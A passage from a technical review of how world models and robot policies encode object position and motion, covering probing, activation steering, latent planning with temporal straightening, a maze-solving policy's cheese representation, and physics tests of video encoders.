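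Waves can't account for all the dimensions, though, because the clips contain only eight directions, and the average activations for those directions span at most seven dimensions once we subtract their overall mean. The other dimensions must come from variation among clips with the same direction, or from the way the procedure removes information.

The number of rounds needed to remove the position probably depends heavily on the removal procedure. Suppose a network stores a position s and an unrelated brightness u as (s + u, u), as in the earlier example. The best probe for s has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves a multiple of s + 2u, which still depends on s, so a second probe will partly succeed. If we instead remove (1, 0), the direction in which the average activation changes with s, only u remains after one round.

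The same holds in general. A linear probe depends on C, the table of covariances between each activation entry and the targets, and its best weights are

W = Σ⁻¹C

where Σ is the table of covariances among the activations themselves. For cos θ and sin θ, C has two columns. Removing those two directions makes every covariance with the targets zero, and no linear probe can then beat guessing the average on that data. Removing W leaves some covariance behind unless W and C happen to span the same plane. Two directions would therefore be enough to erase what 25 rounds of probing erased, apart from chance differences between the fitting clips and new ones.

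Steering has a similar shortcut. Adding the difference vector from rolling direction A to rolling direction B to the activations of A's clips gives them the same average activation as B's clips, so every linear probe's average output will match its average output for B. One vector for each pair of directions should therefore shift the output of even a probe that wasn't used to make the edit, by about the right amount. Joseph and colleagues instead edited along probe directions and the ring of tuned units. They found that control takes dozens of dimensions, but this may be true only of edits along probe directions.

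There are also good reasons for a large encoder to spread a quantity more widely than a small one. V-JEPA 2 has 1,024 numbers per token, compared with 64 in the mountain-car encoder, and it has to represent many objects and textures besides the ball. Some of the information may not be linear at all, in which case a count of linear directions would miss it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that linear probes on the V-JEPA family scored about 43 to 48% on a benchmark of paired physics videos. Small nonlinear probes reached 72 to 88%, and probes that could attend to different moments in the clip exceeded 93%.

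Applying both counts to each model would make the two easier to compare. Probing the mountain-car encoder repeatedly would give its number of linear directions. For V-JEPA 2, one could film balls rolling in 36 directions instead of eight, fit a closed curve through the averages, and check whether moving along the curve changes the predicted motion.

### Motion is not position

Joseph and colleagues knew where the ball was in every frame, but they probed its motion, not its position. A probe for motion can score well by relying on position, and *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) gives an example. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of linear probes on three binary choices: whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, which of two speeds it had, and which of two ways an object moved.

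| Choice | V-JEPA Large | VideoMAE | ViCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 80.8 | 65.1 | 56.9 | 65.3 |
| Speed | 81.2 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Direction of motion | 98.8 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 97.4 |

SigLIP is an image encoder that processes each frame separately, yet it scores 97.4% on direction of motion. In these clips, the object's position at the first time step is enough to determine its direction.

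The random starting positions in Joseph and colleagues' clips rule out this shortcut. But their main probes average over the whole clip, and a ball that rolls right tends to have an average position further to the right. With their speeds, clip length and range of starting positions, the ball's average horizontal position accounts for about a third of the variance in cos θ. This is far below the 0.97 the probe reached after the transition, but it might explain some of the modest scores in earlier layers.

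The confusion is less likely in the other direction, because a single frame shows position but usually not velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) argues that a world model with one embedding per frame has no coordinate for velocity. To check this, it proposes rendering two copies of the system in the same configuration, one with velocity v and the other with −v. If the activations are identical, no probe can tell the two apart. The same check would help explain the mountain-car encoder's puzzling velocity score of 0.90.

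### Where large encoders keep position

In a large encoder, the closest counterpart to the mountain-car curve is one that tracks the camera's position. Musa and colleagues took clips filmed by a moving camera, averaged V-JEPA 2 Large's features over all patches at each time step, and plotted each clip separately. In the middle layers, each clip's points formed a smooth, nearly one-dimensional curve, along which the camera's position changed steadily.

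Time also changes steadily along such a curve, and almost any smooth sequence will form an arch or a wave in a plot of principal components. Some clips in which the camera moved in one direction did trace waves, which Musa and colleagues tentatively connect to similarity that depends only on separation. A clip in which the camera moves forward and then returns along the same path would distinguish position from time. If the curve represents the camera's position, its second half should retrace the first.

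They also compared straight and curved steering between two moments of a clip. Averaged over 200 clips, the curved path stayed closer to the clip's real features at nearly every layer, but they had fitted the curve through those same features, which made this result almost inevitable. To show the effect of an edit, they retrieved the real frame with the most similar features, as in Goodfire's demonstration. They did not run the edited features through later layers or a decoder.

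Video encoders may represent an object's position without using a curve. The mountain-car encoder has to fit the whole scene into one list of numbers, so it needs a numerical code for where the car is. A video encoder keeps a separate token for each patch, so it can represent a ball's position by which token contains the features of a ball. Most of these studies average over tokens, which discards much of this positional information.

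*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) supports this picture. Linear probes on the tokens of a frozen video encoder detected whether a ball was present with a perfect score, even when the ball was only 4 pixels wide. In some clips, a box closed over the ball and moved away with it. Whether the box contained the ball was still detectable from the box's tokens, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00 for 3.5 seconds afterwards. The encoder therefore associates the hidden ball with the right place, but this doesn't show that it carries information about the ball from one moment to the next, because it processes the whole clip at once.

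The encoder's accompanying predictor fills in the features of hidden parts of a video. Its output still contained information about whether the ball had gone into the box, but rarely represented it as a ball at the box's location. The encoder's probe, applied to this output, placed the ball inside the box in 2% of scenes after about half a second and in none later on. A new probe fitted to the predictor's output detected almost perfectly whether the ball had gone into the box.

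If the model represents position mainly by which token contains the object, moving a ball would mean transferring its features from one group of tokens to another and filling the gap with background. A curve might still help with smaller shifts. In V-JEPA 2 a patch is 16 pixels wide, so an object can move several pixels without leaving it, and only the activations within the tokens can record the difference. One could move a ball across a single patch in one-pixel steps, average that token's activations at each step, and fit a spline through the averages, as for the mountain car.

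## Planning, redirecting agents and testing models

Once researchers know how a network represents position, a robot can use that representation to choose actions by comparing its predicted position with a goal. Researchers can also edit the stored position of a target to send an agent somewhere else. Reading or editing the representation can also help them test what a model has learned about physics.

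### Planning by distance between activations

A latent world model can plan without drawing any pictures. The planner encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal, which gives two activations, z₀ and z_g. It then proposes a sequence of K actions, runs the predictor forward from z₀ and computes

cost = ‖ẑ_K − z_g‖²

where ẑ_K is the predicted activation after the last action. The planner changes the actions to lower this cost. It can use gradient descent, which calculates how each action affects the cost and adjusts them all slightly, or the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again near those. In *open-loop* planning, the agent carries out the whole sequence. In *model predictive control* (MPC), it carries out only the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

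All this assumes that a smaller distance between activations means the agent is closer to its goal. The mountain-car encoder violates this assumption. Wurgaft and colleagues found that it gives neighbouring activations to the left wall and the goal, so a planner that used it could score a car at the wall as nearly at the goal. This planning error is an inference from the shape of the curve, not an experimental result.

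A circle with a small gap shows how the planner would go wrong. Suppose a network stores position s, from 0 to 1, at the point (cos 1.9πs, sin 1.9πs), and the goal is s = 1. The cost of ending at s is then

2 − 2 cos(1.9π(1 − s))

The cost is 0.10 at both s = 0 and s = 0.95. As an object moves from s = 0 toward the goal, the cost rises until s = 0.47 and then falls. A planner that makes small improvements would therefore push the object back to the wrong end. The semicircle code is less harmful because the cost falls all the way to the goal, although its slope is zero at the far end.

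Planning further ahead can overcome the rise in cost. Under the mountain-car rules, a car that starts at rest at the wall and always pushes right reaches the flag in 39 steps. A planner that looks 39 steps ahead could find this sequence. One that looks 25 steps ahead would predict the car's position as about −0.20, far around the loop from the goal, and would favor actions that keep the car near the wall. Gravity there is stronger than the engine, so the car couldn't stay at the wall, but the planner might send it back repeatedly.

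One remedy is to measure distance along the curve. The planner finds the intrinsic coordinates of the two activations and minimises the squared difference between these coordinates. This is unreliable where the ends of the curve nearly touch, because a small prediction error there can change the coordinate from one end of the track to the other.

Even the car's true position would be a poor guide in mountain car. A car at rest on the valley floor has to back up the left slope first, which takes it further from the flag. Planning depends on the number of steps remaining, which is determined by velocity as well as position. That number also changes when the start and destination are swapped, since a car can roll from the flag to the valley floor in a few dozen steps but has to swing back and forth to return. An ordinary distance between two activations can't reflect this difference, because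 it is the same in both directions.

### Training the activations to suit the planner

A researcher can also train the encoder so that simple distances and simple planners work. Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Embed to Control*, trained an encoder, a decoder and a predictor together and limited the predictor to the form

zₜ₊₁ = A(zₜ)zₜ + B(zₜ)uₜ + o(zₜ)

Here uₜ is the action, and a network computes the tables A and B and the offset o from the current activation. Near any given activation, the next activation is a linear function of the current one and the action, so with a squared-distance objective, standard control algorithms can directly calculate the best local adjustment to a plan.

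Watter and colleagues also penalised differences between the predicted activation and the encoder's activation for the real next frame. Without this penalty, a predicted activation might decode to a good picture but be one the encoder never produces, so the predictor would not have learned which activation should come next. This is the off-manifold problem, caused here by the model's own predictions instead of a researcher's edit.

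The method was tested on moving an agent across a plane with six obstacles and on swinging up a pendulum, using images as input for both tasks. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| Model | Plane | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, predictor trained separately | 0% | 0% |
| Variational autoencoder, predictor trained separately | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear predictor, linearised while planning | 96.6% | 63.3% |
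| One linear predictor for all activations | 100% | 0% |
| Locally linear predictor | 100% | 90% |

Without the penalty on the predicted activations, the success rate on the pendulum task fell from 90% to zero. The autoencoders that failed on this task reconstructed images of the pendulum more accurately than the model that succeeded. The autoencoders' activations contained the pendulum's position, but in a form the planner could not use.

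*Prediction, Consistency, Curvature* (2019) added a penalty on the predictor's curvature and outperformed Embed to Control on several image-based control tasks. The penalty discourages the predictor from departing from a linear approximation, but it does not directly straighten the path that the activations trace.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise bends in that path. Let vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ be the step from one activation to the next. Their training objective is

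‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ(1 − cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁))

The first term is the prediction error. The second is 0 when two consecutive steps point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when the path reverses. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

To explain why straighter paths help, Wang and colleagues analyse a model with linear dynamics, zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ, where aₜ is the action. They call it ε-straight if A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε. Gradient descent is slow when the cost is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest is the *condition number*. Apart from a factor that depends on B, this number is at most

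((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

For a 25-step plan, the limit is about 15,000 when ε = 0.1 and 2.6 when ε = 0.01. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, including those in the experiments.

The four simulated tasks were getting past a wall, two mazes of different difficulty, and Push-T. The goals were at most 25 time steps away. Each prediction covered five time steps, so the planner planned five predictions ahead. The table shows the success rates for planning with gradient descent, first open-loop and then with MPC, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes. All five models keep separate features for different parts of the image. ResNet is a standard convolutional image network, trained here from scratch.

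| Encoder | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 53 / 77% | 35 / 81% | 41 / 77% | 56 / 66% |
| DINOv2 with trained projector | 80 / 91% | 44 / 81% | 72 / 97% | 70 / 79% |
| The same, with straightening | 91 / 100% | 94 / 100% | 83 / 99% | 77 / 85% |
| ResNet | 1 / 7% | 15 / 66% | 19 / 57% | 71 / 71% |
| The same, with straightening | 85 / 100% | 65 / 99% | 81 / 99% | 71 / 91% |

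Wang and colleagues summarise the improvement as 20 to 60% for open-loop planning and 20 to 30% for MPC. These figures apparently compare their models with frozen DINOv2, and part of the gain comes from training the projector, a small network that compresses DINOv2's features. The effect of the straightening penalty itself is the difference between the second and third rows. For open-loop planning, this is 50 percentage points in the U-shaped maze and 7 to 11 points on the other tasks. For MPC, it is 2 to 19 points.

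The ResNet gains are larger, but without the penalty the success rate on a simple navigation task was only 1%, which suggests that training had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues link these failures to extremely high curvature and possibly degraded features. The penalty may therefore have prevented a training failure as well as improved a working encoder. It did not help on Push-T with MPC when the projector compressed each frame to a single list of numbers, where success was 11% without the penalty and 9% with it.

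Straightening did improve the distances between activations. Wang and colleagues coloured every place in a maze by the distance between its activation and that of a target. After straightening, the colours closely matched the number of steps on the shortest route, even though the training data contained no expert routes. They also built a maze where touching the right wall moves the agent instantly to the left side, and showed a case where the planner used this shortcut. Places at opposite ends of that maze should therefore have nearby activations. By contrast, the fold in the mountain-car code is a problem because the trip between its two ends takes 39 steps.

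Straightening might not remove that fold, because the penalty compares only neighbouring steps. If the activations went once round a circle at an even speed during those 39 steps, each step would turn by about 9° and the penalty would be only 0.013. Using every fifth frame, as Wang and colleagues do, would increase the turn to 46° and the penalty to 0.31. The spacing of frames could therefore matter as much as λ. The penalty also can't straighten the path of a car that stops and rolls back if the activation contains only the car's position, because the activations then have to retrace their path, however position is encoded.

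Success fell when the target was 50 time steps away. On the medium maze, straightening still raised ResNet's success with MPC from 48% to 99%. On Push-T, it changed the rate from 29% to 33% for ResNet and from 27% to 24% for the projector, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 points. The projector's 24% is below the 27% of frozen DINOv2, although Wang and colleagues write that their method outperforms the baseline in every long-distance setting. In the failures they show, the predicted pictures become blurred or no longer match the simulator, which a better distance measure can't correct.

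Activations can also follow a straight path without containing what the planner needs. An encoder that recorded only the time since the start of the clip would trace a straight line, but a planner couldn't use it to reach a goal. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) gives a less extreme example. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, LeWorldModel had the straightest paths of the models compared but a lower planning success rate. Training another model to match the physical state made its paths less straight but improved its planning.

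Finally, a planner depends on the predictor to get the effects of actions right. Resani and Shi point out that planning requires predicting what different actions would do, while ordinary training teaches the model only to predict what happened next in the recordings. If an irrelevant feature always accompanies an action in those recordings, the model can attribute the action's effects to that feature. When they required the model to assign each action to one variable in a synthetic system of four objects and three irrelevant variables, it assigned the action to an irrelevant variable in every test case. Training LeWorldModel on the differences between paired simulator runs made its error in predicting the effects of actions 28.4% lower than that of a control trained on the same runs separately. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing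 model did not.

### Moving an agent's target

Agents without an explicit planner may also represent where their target is. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing this representation would redirect such an agent, a 3.5-million-parameter network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

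About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. These channels encode position as a place on the map, as the patches of a video encoder do, so moving the target doesn't require following a curve.

They first replaced these 11 channels with the same channels from another maze. If the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely action at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information about the maze.

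The researchers then set a single number in one channel to 5.5, at the grid square for a place of their choice. This often sent the mouse there, even though they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. To measure the effect, they used the probabilities π₁, …, πₙ that the network gave to each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square:

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 over all squares for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for the edit to all 11. These numbers are typical probabilities per move, not success rates. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would follow a 20-move path without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts, though it might still arrive after a detour.

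Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. The edits worked less well the further the square was from the usual route to the top-right corner. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited target, as it does real cheese, so controlling where the network represents the cheese doesn't guarantee that the mouse will go there.

Mini and colleagues also tried difference vectors. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If the network's behaviour depended linearly on these directions, adding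 and subtracting each vector should have had opposite effects.

### Steering robots that take instructions

Many current robot policies, called *vision-language-action models*, take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Before editing how such a model represents an object's location, researchers need to check whether the arm movements depend on that location.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six of these policies on five simulated tasks. The researchers swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the policies almost always closed it where the requested object had been during training, although a different object was now there. To find out whether the policies associated that place with the scene or with the instruction, the researchers also changed which object the instruction named. Policies from the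 π family then went to the training place of the newly named object, which showed that they had learned to treat an object's name as a location. One of these policies, π0.5, sometimes reached the moved object.

In a policy like this, a probe might read the object's current location accurately from the image features, yet editing those features might still leave the arm's path unchanged. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a way to trace the instruction's influence through a policy. At each recorded moment, the policy runs again with the original instruction and with altered ones, while the images, the robot's state and the random noise stay fixed. The researchers pass the intermediate activations through the policy's own output layers to turn each one into a provisional arm movement. This avoids the common concern that a separately trained probe computes part of the result itself.

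Researchers have steered robot policies successfully, but by changing something other than a target's location. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports tests on a real robot that follows written directions. The researchers had used simulator data to find a vector that makes the policy reason in words before it acts. The robot first ran the unmodified policy, and the researchers added the vector when an operator saw that the robot had made a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4% over more than 40 trials in 8 scenes.

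These percentages are consistent with 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. If the second figure includes the runs that needed no help, steering rescued 16 of 27 failures. Some of those runs might have recovered with a simple restart or a random vector. In a separate test, random vectors triggered reasoning at most 3% of the time, so the chosen vector has a specific effect on reasoning. That test does not measure how much of the robot's improvement came from the vector. The operator also recognized when the policy had gone wrong, which was information the policy lacked.

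*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushes a robot policy's activations towards those from successful runs. When steered runs succeeded, their activations stayed close to the average for earlier successes, while those of failed runs moved only partway there or drifted back. The paper takes this as evidence that these regions of activation space are linked to carrying out the task. But a robot that is succeeding also receives observations like those in earlier successful runs, so its activations would look similar even if the push had done nothing.

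Researchers can also redirect a robot without finding any internal representation. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) works on a policy that produces movements as a sequence of tokens. The researchers told the robot to pick up "the block" without saying which one, and for one second they inserted tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks. The policy then continued from there. This is a useful baseline for any edit to a stored location, since it requires only the ability to change the policy's output tokens.

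None of these robot experiments repeats the test that was done on the maze network. One could repeat it by recording the activations for two scenes that differ only in where an object is, copying the object's features from one scene into the other, and noting where the gripper closes. If it closes where the object was during training in both cases, the policy isn't using that part of the position code.

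### Surprise at impossible motion

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them impossible events and timing how long they look. A world model allows a more direct measurement, because its prediction error is available at every step:

surpriseₜ = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

A researcher can test a model by showing it two clips that differ only in how an event ends. For example, a ball goes behind a screen in both clips but comes out on the wrong side in one. If the model has learned that objects move continuously, its prediction error should be higher for the impossible clip. A third clip, in which the ball changes colour at the same moment, helps to show whether the error rises because of the impossible motion or would rise with any sudden change in the picture.

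A fold in the position code could make this test miss an impossible event. In the circle with a small gap, an object that jumps from one end of the track to the other moves the activation by only 0.31, the same as a jump of 5% of the track. Similarly, a mountain car that jumped from the wall to the goal might produce little surprise in its encoder's activations. Because the measure can hardly detect such jumps, we could wrongly conclude that the model treats them as possible. Measuring the error in pixels or along the fitted curve would avoid this mistake. Comparing distances between activations for real positions before running a surprise test would show which jumps the test can detect.

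### Changing the input and comparing predictions

A researcher can change something small in the input and see what else changes in the prediction, without waiting for the model to make an error. Aw, Kotar and colleagues build a set of visual tests this way in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). Their model receives one complete video frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what the objects look like, so the visible patches of the second mainly need to show how things have moved.

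Each test has three steps, which Aw and colleagues call perturb, compare and aggregate. To find the outline of an object, they take a small patch of it and place the patch slightly further along in the second frame. The model then predicts a second frame in which more of the scene has moved. The researchers calculate how each pixel moved compared with the prediction made without moving the patch, and mark those that moved far enough. If the model has learned that the parts of an object move together, the marked pixels cover the object and leave out the background.

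One version of the model was trained on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. Without further training, it identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy and came close to specialised systems at tracking motion and outlining objects. On a new physics test, in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, it scored close to 100% in almost every category.

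That physics score may credit wrong predictions, because it counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is. Suppose a small object on a blank background moves to a place that doesn't overlap with its old one, and the model simply erases it. If the object's total squared difference from the background is 1, the first frame has a squared error of 2, with 1 from the object at the old place and 1 from its absence at the new one. The erased picture has an error of 1, so it would pass on squared error alone. Aw and colleagues also use a measure of perceptual similarity, which might catch this, but checking the object's predicted location would be stricter. They note that the test does not cover whether hidden objects continue to exist or whether heavy objects are harder to move.

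These tests only require changing the input and observing the output, so they work even if nobody knows how the model represents position. Examining the model's internals can suggest an explanation for the results. Aw and colleagues found several attention heads that consistently attended to the hand when the model was predicting the motion of the object it pushed. The next step would be to disable those heads and check whether the model predicts pushes less accurately or can no longer predict them at all.

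One can also use each approach to check the other. In mountain car, one could move the car's pixels in the input frame, separately move the encoder's activation along the position curve by the same amount, and compare the model's predictions over the next steps. If the predictions match, the curve captures what the model uses. If they differ, the frame contains information about the car's position that the curve leaves out.

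### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model can predict motion accurately and still have learned the physics poorly. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, giving it the coordinates of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. A model that had organised what it learned around Newton's laws should learn this task easily.

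The model predicted the forces poorly, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, the result did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. Different parts of the data gave different formulas. They conclude that the model relies on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

Their general method, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, measures how a model extends a small amount of new training data. In the simplest case, the true system has a finite number of states, and the researchers repeatedly give each state a random label of 0 or 1. After training a fresh copy of the model on some of the labelled examples, they check two probabilities on other inputs:

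R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = P(different prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 0 has R = 1 and D = 0. A model that uses exactly the true state has R = 1 and D = ½, because two random labels agree half the time. For orbits, where states are continuous, the researchers measure how well the prediction for one input can be calculated from the prediction for another, and compare the result with that of an ideal learner that knows the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses.

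In the force test, a model must predict a force that is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. A model could therefore predict orbits accurately without encoding the planet's mass, and then get the size of the force wrong. The missing mass information shouldn't affect the predicted direction of the force, or how the force changes with distance along a single orbit. Predicting acceleration instead of force would avoid the problem.

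### What activations add to tests of outputs

Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour because an ordinary probe can't determine which of several readable descriptions of the state a model uses. In their Othello tests, models tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even though probes can read the contents of the board from models trained on the game. Models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that depend on the state of the board.

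But a failed output test gives little information about the cause. The robot policies that reach for the wrong place might not detect that the object has moved, or they might detect it and still follow the instruction to the old location. The first problem requires better image features, and the second requires a better connection between those features and the arm. A probe for the object's current location can distinguish the two, provided it works at locations that weren't in its training data.

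For the orbit model, one could probe for a planet's distance from the sun, then edit that distance along its fitted curve while leaving everything else unchanged. The next few predicted positions give the planet's acceleration. If doubling the stored distance cuts this acceleration to a quarter, the model applies Newton's law when it predicts orbits but fails to transfer it to a new task. If the acceleration changes by a different amount or stays the same, the model predicts orbits some other way.
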